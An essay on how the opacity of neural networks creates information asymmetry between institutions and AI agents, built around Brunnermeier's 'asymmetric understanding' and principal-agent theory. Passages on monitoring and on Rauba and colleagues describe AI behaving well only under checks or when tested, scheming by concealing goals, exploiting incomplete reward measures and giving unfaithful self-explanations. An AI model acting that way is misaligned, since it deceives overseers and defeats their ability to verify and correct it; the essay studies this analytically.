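# When an AI's decision rule cannot be put into human terms: non-explainability as a source of information asymmetry

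## Delegation, hidden information and learned decision rules

A decision rule is non-explainable when no account of it is both accurate and usable by people. This problem has become pressing because most modern AI systems rely on neural networks, which are mathematical functions that developers fit to data instead of writing by hand. Lenders use these networks to decide who gets credit, and companies have begun to give AI systems longer tasks with little supervision. But as Beisbart (2026) observes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, even computer scientists struggle to say why a system produces a certain output for a given input.

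An institution that delegates decisions to a system of this kind may not know as much as it would like about how the system makes them. Economists have long studied a similar problem among people, called asymmetric information, in which one party knows facts that the other lacks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers, Brunnermeier (2026) argued that AI adds a deeper problem because people may lack the concepts needed to state a system's decision rule, so that nobody outside the system can fully specify or verify its objective. Brunnermeier calls this "asymmetric understanding". The argument combines the economics of delegation with the computer science of neural networks.

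### Principals, agents and what they hide

In the classic definition of delegation, from Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), a principal engages an agent to act on the principal's behalf and hands over some of the power to decide. Shareholders, for example, are principals, and the manager of their company is their agent. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. Jensen and Meckling counted three resulting costs: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving guarantees, and the loss that remains after both.

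Hidden action arises once the agent is at work. An employer, for example, sees an employee's results but often not the effort behind them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) describes the resulting trade-off. The employer can usually bear risk better than the employee, which favors a fixed salary, but a fixed salary gives an unobserved employee little reason to work hard. Linking pay to performance encourages effort but exposes the employee to bad luck.

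Hidden type concerns what one party knows about itself before any deal. A loan applicant, for example, knows more than the lender about the chance of repayment. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, sets out George Akerlof's model of how such knowledge can ruin a market. Suppose a share λ of the used cars on sale are bad. Buyers value a bad car at w_L and a good one at w_H, but cannot tell them apart, so they will pay at most the average, λw_L + (1 − λ)w_H. If the owners of good cars value them at more than that, they withdraw, and only the bad cars remain. Akerlof saw the same mechanism in Indian credit markets of the 1960s, where local moneylenders charged twice the interest rate of the large cities. An outsider who tried to profit from the difference without knowing the local borrowers risked attracting those least likely to repay.

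Both problems can occur in the same loan market, where they are hard to separate. *Observing Unobservables* (2009) separated them in a field experiment that mailed 58,000 loan offers to former clients of a large South African lender. Each letter offered a randomly chosen interest rate, and clients who accepted then learned their actual contract rate, which could be different. Borrowers who accepted the same offer but were charged different contract rates should differ only in how they behaved, so a gap in their defaults points to hidden action. Borrowers who accepted different offers but had the same contract rate differ in who was willing to sign up, so a gap in their defaults points to hidden type. The experiment found strong evidence of hidden action and weaker evidence of hidden type. By a rough estimate, hidden action accounted for 13 to 21 percent of defaults.

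### Why audits, reports and contracts usually help

The missing facts in these cases are ordinary. The lender does not know that the borrower's job is shaky, but would know what to do if it learned this. Much of the economics of delegation is about how to obtain such facts or manage without them.

Contracts can reduce some of the problems caused by hidden information. Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell showed independently in 1979 that pay should depend on every outcome that carries information about what the agent did. A manager's bonus should therefore depend on the company's share price relative to those of similar companies, which removes the luck they all share. An insurer that cannot see how risky its customers are can offer both a cheap policy with a large deductible and an expensive one with full cover, so that customers' choices reveal their risk. When nobody can foresee every case,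 a contract can still specify who decides if the parties disagree. An ordinary bank loan, for example, lets the lender take the collateral if the borrower stops paying.

Jensen and Meckling's theory explains why managers voluntarily give accounting reports to creditors and shareholders, and why they pay independent auditors to vouch for the reports.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested the effect of audits experimentally in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. A random selection of villages learned in advance that the government audit agency would inspect their project, which raised the chance of an audit from about 4 percent to near certainty. Engineers dug core samples from the finished roads, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken then compared the resulting estimates with the villages' own accounts, line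 by line, to measure missing spending. The threat of an audit cut missing spending by about eight percentage points. Almost 20 percent still went missing, perhaps because the auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom proof of theft. The threat of an audit also led to more project jobs going to relatives of the officials in charge. The audits could reduce missing spending because the village, the auditors and the engineers all understood gravel, sand and wages in the same way.

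### A written rule and a learned one

Suppose a lender has two ways to decide on the same application. One is a written rule that requires a credit score of at least 680 and debt payments of no more than 36 percent of income. An applicant has a score of 700 and spends 40 percent of income on debt payments. Under the written rule, the lender declines the application because the debt payments are too high.

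The lender also has a neural network that takes in 272 facts about the applicant and the local economy and returns a probability of default. The lender declines anyone above 10 percent, and this applicant's probability is 14 percent. The applicant is invented, but *Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk* (Sirignano, Sadhwani and Giesecke, 2016) describes a real network with 272 inputs, built from the records of more than 120 million American mortgages. It has five layers of 140 to 200 nodes each between its inputs and its outputs.

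A node does very little. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. In *PDx* (2025), a credit-scoring system for digital lenders, that function passes on positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A whole layer then computes

h_j = max(0, W_j h_{j−1} + b_j),

where h_0 is the applicant's data, W_j holds the weights of layer j and b_j its constants. The last layer returns the score.

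Developers choose the inputs, the number of layers and the data, but a training program sets the weights, which start at random values. The program runs a past borrower through the network and compares the predicted probability of default, p, with the outcome, y, which is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. A formula called the loss measures the gap, commonly as −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is small when the network gave a high probability to the actual outcome. The program uses calculus to find the direction in which a slight change to each weight would lower the loss, shifts all the weights a little in that direction, and repeats the process many times with more borrowers. The weights at the end of training determine the decision rule. Sirignano and colleagues write that in the mortgage network, the relationship between risk factors and loan performance is "entirely dictated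 by the data themselves".

If every node feeds every node in the next layer, a network of this size has more than 100,000 weights. The lender can store them all, along with every intermediate value for the declined applicant, and rerun the calculation to get 14 percent again. But it cannot tell from these numbers why the applicant was declined. Brunnermeier describes modern networks as traceable at the machine level but difficult to explain in human terms.

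The mortgage network illustrates why. Sirignano and colleagues found that the state unemployment rate explained more about borrowers than any other variable, but its effect depends on other variables. As unemployment rises from 7 to 11 percent, borrowers with low credit scores become much less likely to pay off their mortgage early, while the likelihood barely changes for those with high scores. Below 7 percent, the two groups respond alike. Unemployment also makes borrowers more likely to fall behind, but that effect disappears once the house has doubled in value. No weight in the network represents "the importance of unemployment". The researchers found these patterns by plotting the network's predictions against two or three variables at a time, which is already a partial translation into human concepts. They also found interactions among more variables than such plots can fully show.

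A lender that lets the network make credit decisions becomes its principal. The lender adopted credit scoring to learn about its borrowers' hidden types, and now depends on an agent whose decision rule is also hidden. Brunnermeier regards this as the break with the standard principal-agent problem, because sampling and after-the-fact review help only if the principal can interpret the resulting observations. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds the other remedies weakened too. Bonuses and fines have no obvious effect on a system that does not value money, and many failures of AI agents come from incompetence, which incentives do not fix. Monitoring becomes expensive when a system acts faster and on a larger scale than people can follow. Brunnermeier also notes that the lender remains responsible for the decision.

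### Four questions about one refusal

The phrase "black box" runs together several complaints, which the declined application helps to separate.

Both rules can be recorded, the written one as a sentence and the learned one as a file of weights and the code that runs it. Recording a rule does not, however, give everyone access to it. The applicant, and perhaps a regulator, may have only black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs and see outputs while the file stays with the lender or its supplier.

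A translation of a decision rule into human concepts has to be good enough for a person to predict and evaluate the decisions. The written rule needs no translation, while the network's rule can be translated more or less well. A loan officer who had studied the charts of Sirignano and colleagues could often say whether a rise in unemployment would raise or lower a score, but probably not whether a particular applicant would score above or below 10 percent.

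People can often check an AI's decisions without translating its decision rule into human terms. AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predictions, and comparisons with data show that a high fraction of them are very accurate. Beisbart considers it fair to say that this record justifies believing the network's next prediction. The lender can similarly check whether about 6 in every 100 borrowers with a score of 6 percent default. But its record stops at the 10 percent cut-off, because it never finds out whether the applicants it declined would have repaid. Even if the scores are accurate on average, a particular applicant's score may be wrong, and the scores may become less accurate if the economy changes.

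*Can its objective be stated and verified?* Developers can state the training target exactly, since it is the loss formula. The objective, meaning what the decisions tend to bring about across situations, may be different. If house prices rose throughout the years covered by the training data, a network that favoured applicants in fast-rising districts would have done well on its target, and would keep favouring them after prices fell. The objective of the written rule can be unclear too, since anyone can understand its two conditions and still not know whether the lender picked 36 percent to limit losses or to keep out certain customers. But an outsider can work out the effects of two known conditions on any group of applicants far more easily than the effects of the network.

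### The main kinds of explanation

Some developers avoid the translation problem by building simple models that people can read. *Context-Adaptive Thresholding for Conditionally Representative Monitoring and Classification* (2026) tests a credit rule, close to the lender's written one, that requires a credit score above a threshold set by the size of the loan. It performed on par with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and better than several other methods. But the transformer had only the same two inputs, so the comparison does not show what hundreds of inputs would add. In *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025), Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues give some idea from the lender Nubank, where they combined the usual hand-made summaries of a customer's finances with a transformer that takes in raw transactions. This raised AUC, the probability that a model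 ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, by 1.25 percent in relative terms. Nubank put the model to use for over 100 million people, so it apparently considered even a gain of that size worth a less readable system.

Post-hoc explanations describe a network's decision without changing the network. A feature attribution divides the score among the inputs and might assign five of the applicant's 14 points to debt. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have reversed the decision, such as changing debt payments to 33 percent of income. Both can be useful to the applicant, but Brunnermeier calls them partial answers because they need not reveal the mechanism that produced the score. Where inputs interact as strongly as they do in the mortgage network, an attribution for one applicant may also be a poor guide to how the inputs affect the next applicant's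 score.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the features and causal pathways inside the network that produce an output. In the lender's case, they might look for a group of nodes that responds to unstable income, then alter its activity and see how the score changes. This work has recovered some recognisable features in large models, but Brunnermeier judges that current methods often still do not give a faithful causal account of a complex decision.

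The remaining kind is a model's own account of itself. A scoring network returns only a number, but a language model can write out its reasoning before it answers (its chain of thought) or justify the answer when asked. This text can expose assumptions and help people catch errors, but it is another output of the same model and may not match the computation behind the answer. If a model attributed a loan refusal to the applicant's debts, the lender would have to test that explanation, for instance by lowering the debt figure and seeing whether the decision changed.

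## The argument that AI agents and people may lack shared concepts

A lender who doubts an applicant's income can ask for payslips, because both know what a payslip shows. Brunnermeier's argument concerns delegation without this kind of shared understanding. The paper is openly speculative, and Ann Saphir of Reuters called it "heavy on the philosophical" and mostly devoid of equations. It concentrates on bad outcomes, though Brunnermeier expects that the benefits of AI to finance will probably outweigh them.

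The argument has five premises:

1. People can delegate to one another, and check the results, because each can interpret the terms in which the other describes the world.
2. An AI agent acts on categories and causal links that it acquired in training, and people have no adequate translation of them.
3. The same agent can predict people well, because developers trained it on much of what people have written.
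4. Developers cannot write down everything they want, so the agent's objective may differ from theirs.
5. The agent adapts to its circumstances and may act strategically, so its past record is a poor guide to what it will do next.

If all five are true, people cannot fully specify the agent's objective or verify it from outside, and they may not notice when the agent works against them. More disclosure would not help much, because they could not interpret it.

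### What it means to understand something

Brunnermeier compares understanding to having a good map. The map covers the possible situations and actions, how one leads to another, and the categories that group situations so there are few enough to reason about.

The formal definition is relative to a question. The question specifies a quantity a, a set of interventions i under which the answer has to hold, and a tolerance ε within which two answers count as the same. A model M provides understanding if, for every such intervention and every correct refinement M′ of the model,

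‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε.

A refinement is a more detailed version of the model, so the condition means that no further true detail would change the answer by more than ε.

Suppose a lender wants to know next year's default rate to within one percentage point. Its model M is d = 2 + 0.5u, where d is the default rate and u the unemployment rate, both in percent. If unemployment rises to 7 percent, M gives 5.5 percent. A more detailed model M′ separates borrowers whose houses are worth more than their loans from borrowers whose houses are worth less. At that level of unemployment, 5 percent of the first group and 13 percent of the second default. If one borrower in ten belongs to the second group, M′ gives 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 13 = 5.8 percent. The two answers differ by 0.3 points, so the extra detail doesn't matter to the lender.

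Now suppose house prices also fall, and four borrowers in ten end up in the riskier group. M still gives 5.5 percent, but M′ gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 13 = 8.2 percent, and the gap of 2.7 points exceeds the tolerance. On Brunnermeier's definition, the lender does not understand defaults for a question that includes falling house prices, though it may still understand them for a question that involves no change in house prices.

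A model can therefore forecast well for years without providing understanding. Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique: a relationship estimated under one policy may break down under another because people change their behavior in response. The definition also means that no one can prove they understand something, only be refuted, since someone may always discover a correct refinement that overturns the answer. This is as true of people's understanding of one another as of their understanding of AI, so the lack of final proof cannot set AI apart.

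### When understanding runs in one direction

In Brunnermeier's sense, two parties share understanding when each can interpret and evaluate the other's categories and causal claims. They can still disagree, as when one trader expects the central bank to raise interest rates and another expects a cut, but each knows what the other is predicting. Two people can also share an understanding that is mistaken.

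Understanding between two parties is asymmetric for a given class of questions when the first understands how the second will respond to the relevant situations and interventions, but the second's best available model of the first fails the tolerance test and so is systematically wrong.

Suppose an AI agent applies for loans on behalf of customers and can predict how loan officers will react to a new document or a change in the lending rules. The officers' best model of the agent is that it reports income accurately, which fits all of last year's applications. But the agent reports accurately only where the lender's form cross-checks the figures. When the lender shortens the form and removes those checks, the officers' model fails, although the agent has not changed.

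Brunnermeier considers a stricter definition, under which one party understands everything the other understands and more, but rejects it as too demanding. People have knowledge that training data may lack, including recent events, private facts and the habits of particular institutions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a 2026 paper on AI assistants, describes the resulting barrier as mutual, because an agent can learn about the user's inner state only through indirect traces and the user depends on logs and explanations to learn about the agent. One side may still predict better than the other, but the size of AI's advantage, and even which side has the advantage in a given domain, would have to be measured. Brunnermeier gives reasons to expect an AI advantage but does not measure it.

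### Move 37

Brunnermeier's main illustration comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played a match against the Korean champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. They saw its value only later, and the move contributed significantly to AlphaGo's win.

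Both sides could see the board and knew the rules, but neither could examine every possible continuation. Each therefore relied on learned ways of judging positions, and these differed. AlphaGo had studied the games of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. DeepMind trained a successor, AlphaGo Zero, without any human games, and it surpassed the earlier program after three days of training. Brunnermeier takes this as evidence that training can produce strategies that people never demonstrated.

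On Brunnermeier's account, AlphaGo understood the game when it played the move, while the experts misread AlphaGo. The asymmetry disappeared once the commentators understood the move's logic and could translate it into human terms. Brunnermeier concludes that non-explainability is necessary for asymmetric understanding, because the misreading can last only as long as nobody has an adequate translation. It is not sufficient, because the opaque party must also understand something. An erratic system may be impossible to explain and still have no advantage over anyone, and there is no asymmetry between two AI traders that cannot understand each other.

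The example fits the definition less well than Brunnermeier suggests. Asymmetric understanding requires that AlphaGo could predict its opponent's responses, but the episode shows only that it could evaluate positions. A strong move in Go can succeed without a model of the particular opponent. Everyone also knew that DeepMind had built AlphaGo to win, and the rules of Go determined whether it did. Move 37 shows that experts can misread a single decision by a machine whose goal they know, but it does not show that they would be unable to identify a machine's goal.

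It is also hard to say whether the experts lacked AlphaGo's concepts or had not looked far enough ahead. Economists already study players who reason to different depths about the same game, and Brunnermeier wants to distinguish this from asymmetric understanding. The argument is that if AlphaGo had used the same concepts as the experts and only reasoned a few steps further, they would have recognized its logic as soon as they traced it. But the experts did eventually recognize it, and we can't tell from the delay alone which explanation is correct.

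### Why nobody had to explain aspirin

People often trust things they cannot explain. Brunnermeier's example is aspirin, which went on sale in 1899. Doctors learned its effects through clinical observation and statistics, and John Vane explained its mechanism only in 1971. According to Brunnermeier, this explanation did not change how doctors prescribed it. The coarse model they had used for seven decades passed the tolerance test because the added detail did not change the answers that mattered.

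Few patients could have evaluated the evidence for aspirin themselves, so they relied on doctors, scientists and regulators who could. Brunnermeier calls this collective understanding, which means that at least one member of a group understands each part of a subject and institutions give the others good reason to trust that member. In the paper's extreme scenario, an AI system's understanding exceeds everything that people know collectively. A customer who doesn't understand a bank's software is in a much milder situation if the bank's engineers do.

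Three properties made it safe to judge aspirin by its effects. It was stable, so trial results remained valid. It was bounded, with a single route of action that a limited number of trials could characterize. And it was non-strategic, since a drug cannot fabricate evidence about itself. An AI agent may lack all three. Developers update it, its range of possible actions grows with its abilities, and it might behave well only when it detects a test. Brunnermeier cites experiments in which some language models changed their behavior in response to signs of oversight, but notes that the researchers deliberately constructed the situations and that the results do not establish how common this is in ordinary use.

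By these standards, the mortgage network described earlier is more like aspirin than a strategic agent. Its weights stay fixed between updates, its only output is a probability, and it does not respond to being watched. The lender can test it on past borrowers much as doctors test a drug, although those tests may become obsolete if the economy changes. Opacity alone is therefore a reason for the lender to be cautious and test repeatedly. The stronger conclusion, that outsiders cannot verify a system's goals, depends heavily on the premise that the system adapts and may act strategically.

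### Four differences from a human agent

Brunnermeier contrasts AI agents with the human agents of standard economic theory in four respects. The first is what is hidden from the principal. The buyer of a used car knows it is either good or bad, and an employer knows what it means for an employee to work hard or to shirk, even if neither can tell which is the case. With an AI agent, the decision rule itself is hidden, and the principal may not be able to list the possible rules.

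In standard theory, an agent's interests diverge from the principal's because people dislike effort, whereas an AI agent's interests diverge because its developers specified the reward incompletely. Suppose a bank tells a trading system to maximize returns subject to a limit on measured risk, and the measure ignores how large the rarest losses could be. The system may find trades that look safe by that measure but could ruin the bank. A human trader with a bonus tied to the same numbers might find them too, so the difference is partly a matter of degree. But the human also has to consider dismissal, prosecution and reputation, none of which affects the system unless someone builds it into the objective or the constraints.

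The third contrast is in monitoring, where Brunnermeier's claim that non-explainability undermines audits seems too broad. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* points out that digital agents can preserve detailed records of their tool calls, messages, memory updates and delegated tasks, far more than most employers have about their staff. The engineers who dug up the Indonesian roads did not need to know how village officials thought, and an auditor can similarly establish whether an AI agent exceeded a trading limit. But the auditor may be unable to infer from a clean record how the agent would behave under new conditions, so non-explainability weakens checks on an agent's objectives more than checks on its actions.

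The last difference concerns honest reporting. The revelation principle states that if some set of rules achieves an outcome with self-interested agents, then so does a scheme that asks them for their private information, or "type", and gives them no reason to lie. Economists therefore need to consider only schemes of this kind. Brunnermeier argues that the principle fails for AI agents because they have no type to report and their after-the-fact explanations are cheap talk, the game theorists' term for statements that require no sacrifice and that no incentive keeps honest. An agent might even benefit from being hard to interpret.

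### "Even in principle" or "in practice"

Near the start of the paper, Brunnermeier writes that people cannot interpret an AI agent's decision rule "even in principle". The later discussion of Move 37 requires only that the rule remain unexplained "in practice", and Brunnermeier also says that explainability is not all-or-nothing. The "in principle" claim implies that no amount of research or time would produce an explanation, while the "in practice" claim allows that people may find one soon, as they did in Go.

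The paper's evidence concerns the failures of current interpretability methods, so it supports the weaker claim but leaves open what better methods could do. The philosophical paper *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters 2022) contains a possible argument for the stronger claim. It describes some networks as opaque in principle because their parts interact in ways too complex for anyone to trace, so that no exhaustive, fully faithful and intelligible account of a decision is possible. But Brunnermeier's definition of understanding requires only an account that answers a particular question within a tolerance, and a network with no exhaustive account could still have one of this kind.

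Some of Brunnermeier's conclusions need only the weaker claim. A trader with seconds to react to a price movement can't use an explanation that arrives a month later, and neither can a central bank in the middle of a crisis. Such delays are enough to motivate the paper's preference for blunt rules and for keeping a separate market where people can trade without AI.

Other conclusions hold only if the failure of translation lasts. Brunnermeier writes that a central bank would recognize an AI agent's trap after the event, as the Go experts recognized Move 37, but also that traders' manipulation of a central bank could escape detection even then. The second outcome requires that investigators never come to understand the manipulation. The claim to have found a new kind of economic problem also depends on the failure lasting. Economists already have models of people who overlook possible events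 or misunderstand causes. Brunnermeier distinguishes models of causal misunderstanding from asymmetric understanding because those models use a vocabulary everyone shares, so the gap could in principle be translated.

Brunnermeier's account of AI development suggests an intermediate position, in which people can come to understand each AI system but may not do so before a newer one replaces it. Suppose that analysts need six months to work out how a trading system makes decisions, and that its developers replace it every three. By the time the analysts can explain a system, it is no longer in use. Each information asymmetry is temporary, but every new system creates another. This position could support most of the paper's conclusions without claiming that any system is impossible to explain. It does need evidence about how fast AI changes and how fast people come to understand it, and Brunnermeier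 lists measuring the gap between the two as a task for future research.

### Are people any easier to read?

The economist Raghuram Rajan, the discussant at Jackson Hole, questioned the comparison between people and AI in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*. One of his doubts was whether the contest will be between humans and AI, or between two sides that each have humans and AI. A central bank might use its own AI systems to interpret an AI trader that its staff can't understand.

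Brunnermeier anticipates this idea and answers that it moves the problem, because the central bank then has to understand its own system well enough to trust it. Consulting many systems helps only if they differ. A hundred near-copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is little more informative than one model's answer. This is a good reply to the suggestion that AI assistance removes the asymmetry, but it does not fully answer Rajan, because the central bank can test its own system on cases with known answers and has more control over it than over a trader's. If AI assistance works even moderately well, the main disadvantage may fall on people and institutions with poor AI rather than on people in general.

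Rajan also questioned whether people are less prone than AI to misalignment and unexplained decisions. People in finance already use safeguards such as collateral and supervision to deal with people they do not understand. Rajan wondered whether asymmetric understanding would make an already complicated world qualitatively different.

Psychologists have good evidence that people explain their own judgments poorly. In a 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgments and instead offer causes that seem plausible. In later experiments on "choice blindness", which Peters summarizes, researchers asked participants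 to pick the more attractive of two faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most did not notice, and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use such evidence to argue that critics hold AI to a double standard. Loan officers, for example, may be swayed within seconds by how well an applicant dresses, and then give a respectable reason for the decision. People who ask a judge or an official to justify a decision expect a few sentences about the decisive considerations, not an account of what happened in that person's brain. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but think the explanation should usually take this everyday form rather than describe the system's internal workings.

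In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill rejects the double standard argument, which he reduces to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are. The second is that, if so, the concern that AI should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. A bank may tolerate opaque loan officers because it has no alternative, and still reasonably want more transparency from a system that will make all its lending decisions, since a flaw in that system would affect every applicant rather than just one officer's.

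Peters challenges the first premise. When people give reasons for what they did, they often commit themselves to acting on those reasons in the future. A loan officer who claims to have refused an applicant for excessive debt may be wrong about the cause, but is now under some pressure to treat the next indebted applicant the same way. Giving the explanation therefore makes it more accurate. Many tools for explaining AI instead vary a network's inputs, fit a simple model to the resulting changes in its decisions, and present that model as the explanation. This process does not change the network. Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent for this reason. The argument also applies less clearly to language models, because a model's stated reasons become part of the input for whatever it writes next.

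Another reply, which Peters attributes to Maclure, is that courts, professional norms and other social checks can compensate for the limits of individual human reasoning. Like Brunnermeier's similar idea of collective understanding, this reply applies to AI only if someone in the institution can evaluate the system's decisions.

The evidence of human opacity weakens Brunnermeier's fourth contrast more than the others. If people also invent their explanations after the fact, doing so does not distinguish AI from them. Nor does the revelation principle depend on accurate introspection. When an insurer offers several policies, customers' choices reveal which of them expect to make claims, whether or not they can explain their own thinking. But the central claim about shared concepts still holds. Nisbett and Wilson found that outside observers who guessed at people's reasons tended to give much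 the same reasons as the people themselves. Both groups could be wrong about the true cause and still understand each other, which is what Brunnermeier means by sharing a mistaken map.

### The case for keeping the ordinary framework

Several authors think existing principal-agent theory already covers AI agents. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that it applies wherever an agent has private information and goals that conflict with the principal's, including in systems where one language model supervises others. The private information may be in a model's weights, in its unreported reasoning, or in documents that only it has read. AI safety researchers call it "scheming" when an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, but Rauba and colleagues consider much of the safety researchers' vocabulary unnecessary.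 In principal-agent terms, a deployed system that conceals what it is doing is a case of hidden action, and one that conceals its goals until its developers release it is a case of hidden type.

If the old categories fit, the old remedies may also work. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who cannot see whether a miner works hard. A find is worth either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger one from one in three to two in three. The owner can motivate the miner without understanding how the miner thinks, by paying a $100 bonus for the larger find. The bonus makes the effort worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

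This works because the owner wants gold, which anyone can weigh. The bonus would be much less useful if the owner could measure only a rough substitute for the real goal, as Brunnermeier expects with AI. Rauba and colleagues also consider the objection that better technology will let principals observe everything inside an agent. They reply that seeing an agent's internal states would not guarantee a reliable inference about its intentions. Their reply is close to Brunnermeier's claim about missing translations, and it is in some tension with the view that nothing new is involved.

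In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) also uses the principal-agent framework and classes the opacity of neural networks as a form of hidden type. The label is reasonable, since a company that adopts such a network takes on an agent whose characteristics it cannot fully assess. But the standard remedies for hidden type assume that the principal knows which types are possible. An insurer can design one policy for careful drivers and another for reckless ones because it already has those categories. LaCroix accepts that complex systems may become too opaque to verify by any feasible method, and concludes that institutions will have to manage misalignment continually instead of expecting engineers to solve it.

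Kolt also keeps the framework while doubting its usual remedies, and uses an example to show how much it still covers. A user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform. This raises the questions of whether the agent may hand part of the task to another agent, when it must ask for permission, and who pays if it causes harm. Lawyers have long asked such questions about human agents, and the questions would arise even if the AI's decision rule were fully explainable.

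Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* is the most direct challenge to the idea that AI's superior understanding creates a special danger. Hanson, an economist, wrote this blog post before Brunnermeier's paper, in response to other predictions of AI catastrophe. He observes that research on delegation has not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, other things being equal. Models in this research usually assume that agents reason perfectly, yet the principal's losses are typically modest. Hanson compares people who rely on AI to a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help running a kingdom, and says it is far from obvious that the child would do better with less capable ministers. He argues that those who think AI is different need to explain why.

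The models Hanson relies on generally give the principal the same powers of reasoning as the agent and a full list of what the agent might do, so they are not evidence that a principal without these advantages would fare equally well. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that political institutions rest on a similar assumption. A legislature can delegate to a central bank because it can monitor the bank, judge its performance and withdraw its powers. If a vastly more capable AI were in charge, the relationship might reverse, with the agent understanding the principal far better than the principal understood the agent. Rost's example is a hypothetical superintelligence with authority to govern, a much more extreme case than any lender or trader now faces.

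Hanson's child monarch falls between these cases. The child cannot evaluate the treasurer's decisions, but other adults at court can, and a capable treasurer with honest auditors may well be better than a dull one. The comparison holds for AI agents as long as someone, perhaps with the help of other machines, can audit their decisions.

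## Theory of when one agent's concepts can be translated into another's

A loan officer and a neural network sort the same six loan files. The officer can describe applicants only as salaried or self-employed and as low-debt or high-debt. Files 1 and 2 come from salaried, low-debt applicants, files 3 and 4 from salaried, high-debt applicants, and files 5 and 6 from self-employed, low-debt applicants, so the officer sorts them into three pairs. The network, which also has the applicants' bank transactions, puts files 1, 4 and 5 in one group and files 2, 3 and 6 in another.

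Each of the network's groups contains one file from every pair, so the officer cannot describe a group using any combination of their own words. The officer can identify the first group only by listing its members. The list is accurate, but the officer cannot use it to predict where the network would put a seventh file.

### Three senses of "untranslatable"

Someone who calls the network's group untranslatable could mean that no description of it exists, that no short description exists, or that no description exists in the officer's current vocabulary.

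The list describes the groups, and the network's weights describe the rule behind them, since they determine where any future file will go. The claim that no description exists is therefore false here. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, conclude that any function is interpretable in principle. On their definition, a function is interpretable to a person if applying it to the data and translating the result into human terms always gives the same answer as translating the data first and letting the person work it out. Some translation and some line of reasoning will always make the two answers match, though both may be too complicated for anyone to use.

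Checking that the routes agree is also hard, because the number of possible cases doubles with every yes-or-no input. If the 272 inputs of the mortgage network described earlier were all yes-or-no facts, there would be roughly 10^82 possible applicants. Barbiero and colleagues show that the task shrinks if a small set of concepts preserves everything relevant to the decision. With ten yes-or-no concepts, there would be only 1,024 combinations to check.

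The claim that no short description exists is more plausible. There are 2^n ways to pick a group from n files and far fewer short descriptions, so most possible groups have no description much shorter than a list of their members. Networks do not learn arbitrary groups, since a rule that works on new applicants must exploit some regularity, but stating that regularity in words might take thousands of conditions.

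With their current vocabulary, the officer can describe only 8 of the 64 groups that six files can form, counting the empty group and the full set. Suppose the officer notices from the transactions that applicants 1, 4 and 5 run out of money shortly before every payday, while the others do not, and starts calling such applicants "stretched". By combining this word with the old ones, the officer can distinguish all six files, and so describe all 64 groups, and can also classify a seventh file.

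Barbiero and colleagues define a concept as a set of objects and a set of sentences that determine each other. Files 1 and 2 form a concept for the officer with the descriptions "salaried" and "low-debt", because no other file satisfies both descriptions and the two files share no others. Files 1, 4 and 5 share no description in the old vocabulary, so they form a concept only after the officer adds "stretched".

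Brunnermeier's "even in principle" claim seems to require that no description exists, or at least none that people could ever use. The argument about missing concepts is closer to the claim about vocabulary, which people can extend.

### Quine and the limits of behavior as evidence

Even if people have words for all of an agent's concepts, they may be unable to tell from its behavior which ones it uses. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any other. They say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, so the linguist guesses that it means "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so the linguist cannot distinguish these meanings by pointing. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as the last one, but only after translating the word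 for "same", and that translation is uncertain for the same reason.

Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers do. According to *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), he assumed that observable behavior is the only evidence language users have, and argued that it cannot single out one way of dividing the world into objects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* distinguishes an argument about what individual words refer to from a broader one based on the fact that different theories can fit the same evidence. Quine thought more evidence would not settle the choice between translations, because there is no further fact about which one is correct.

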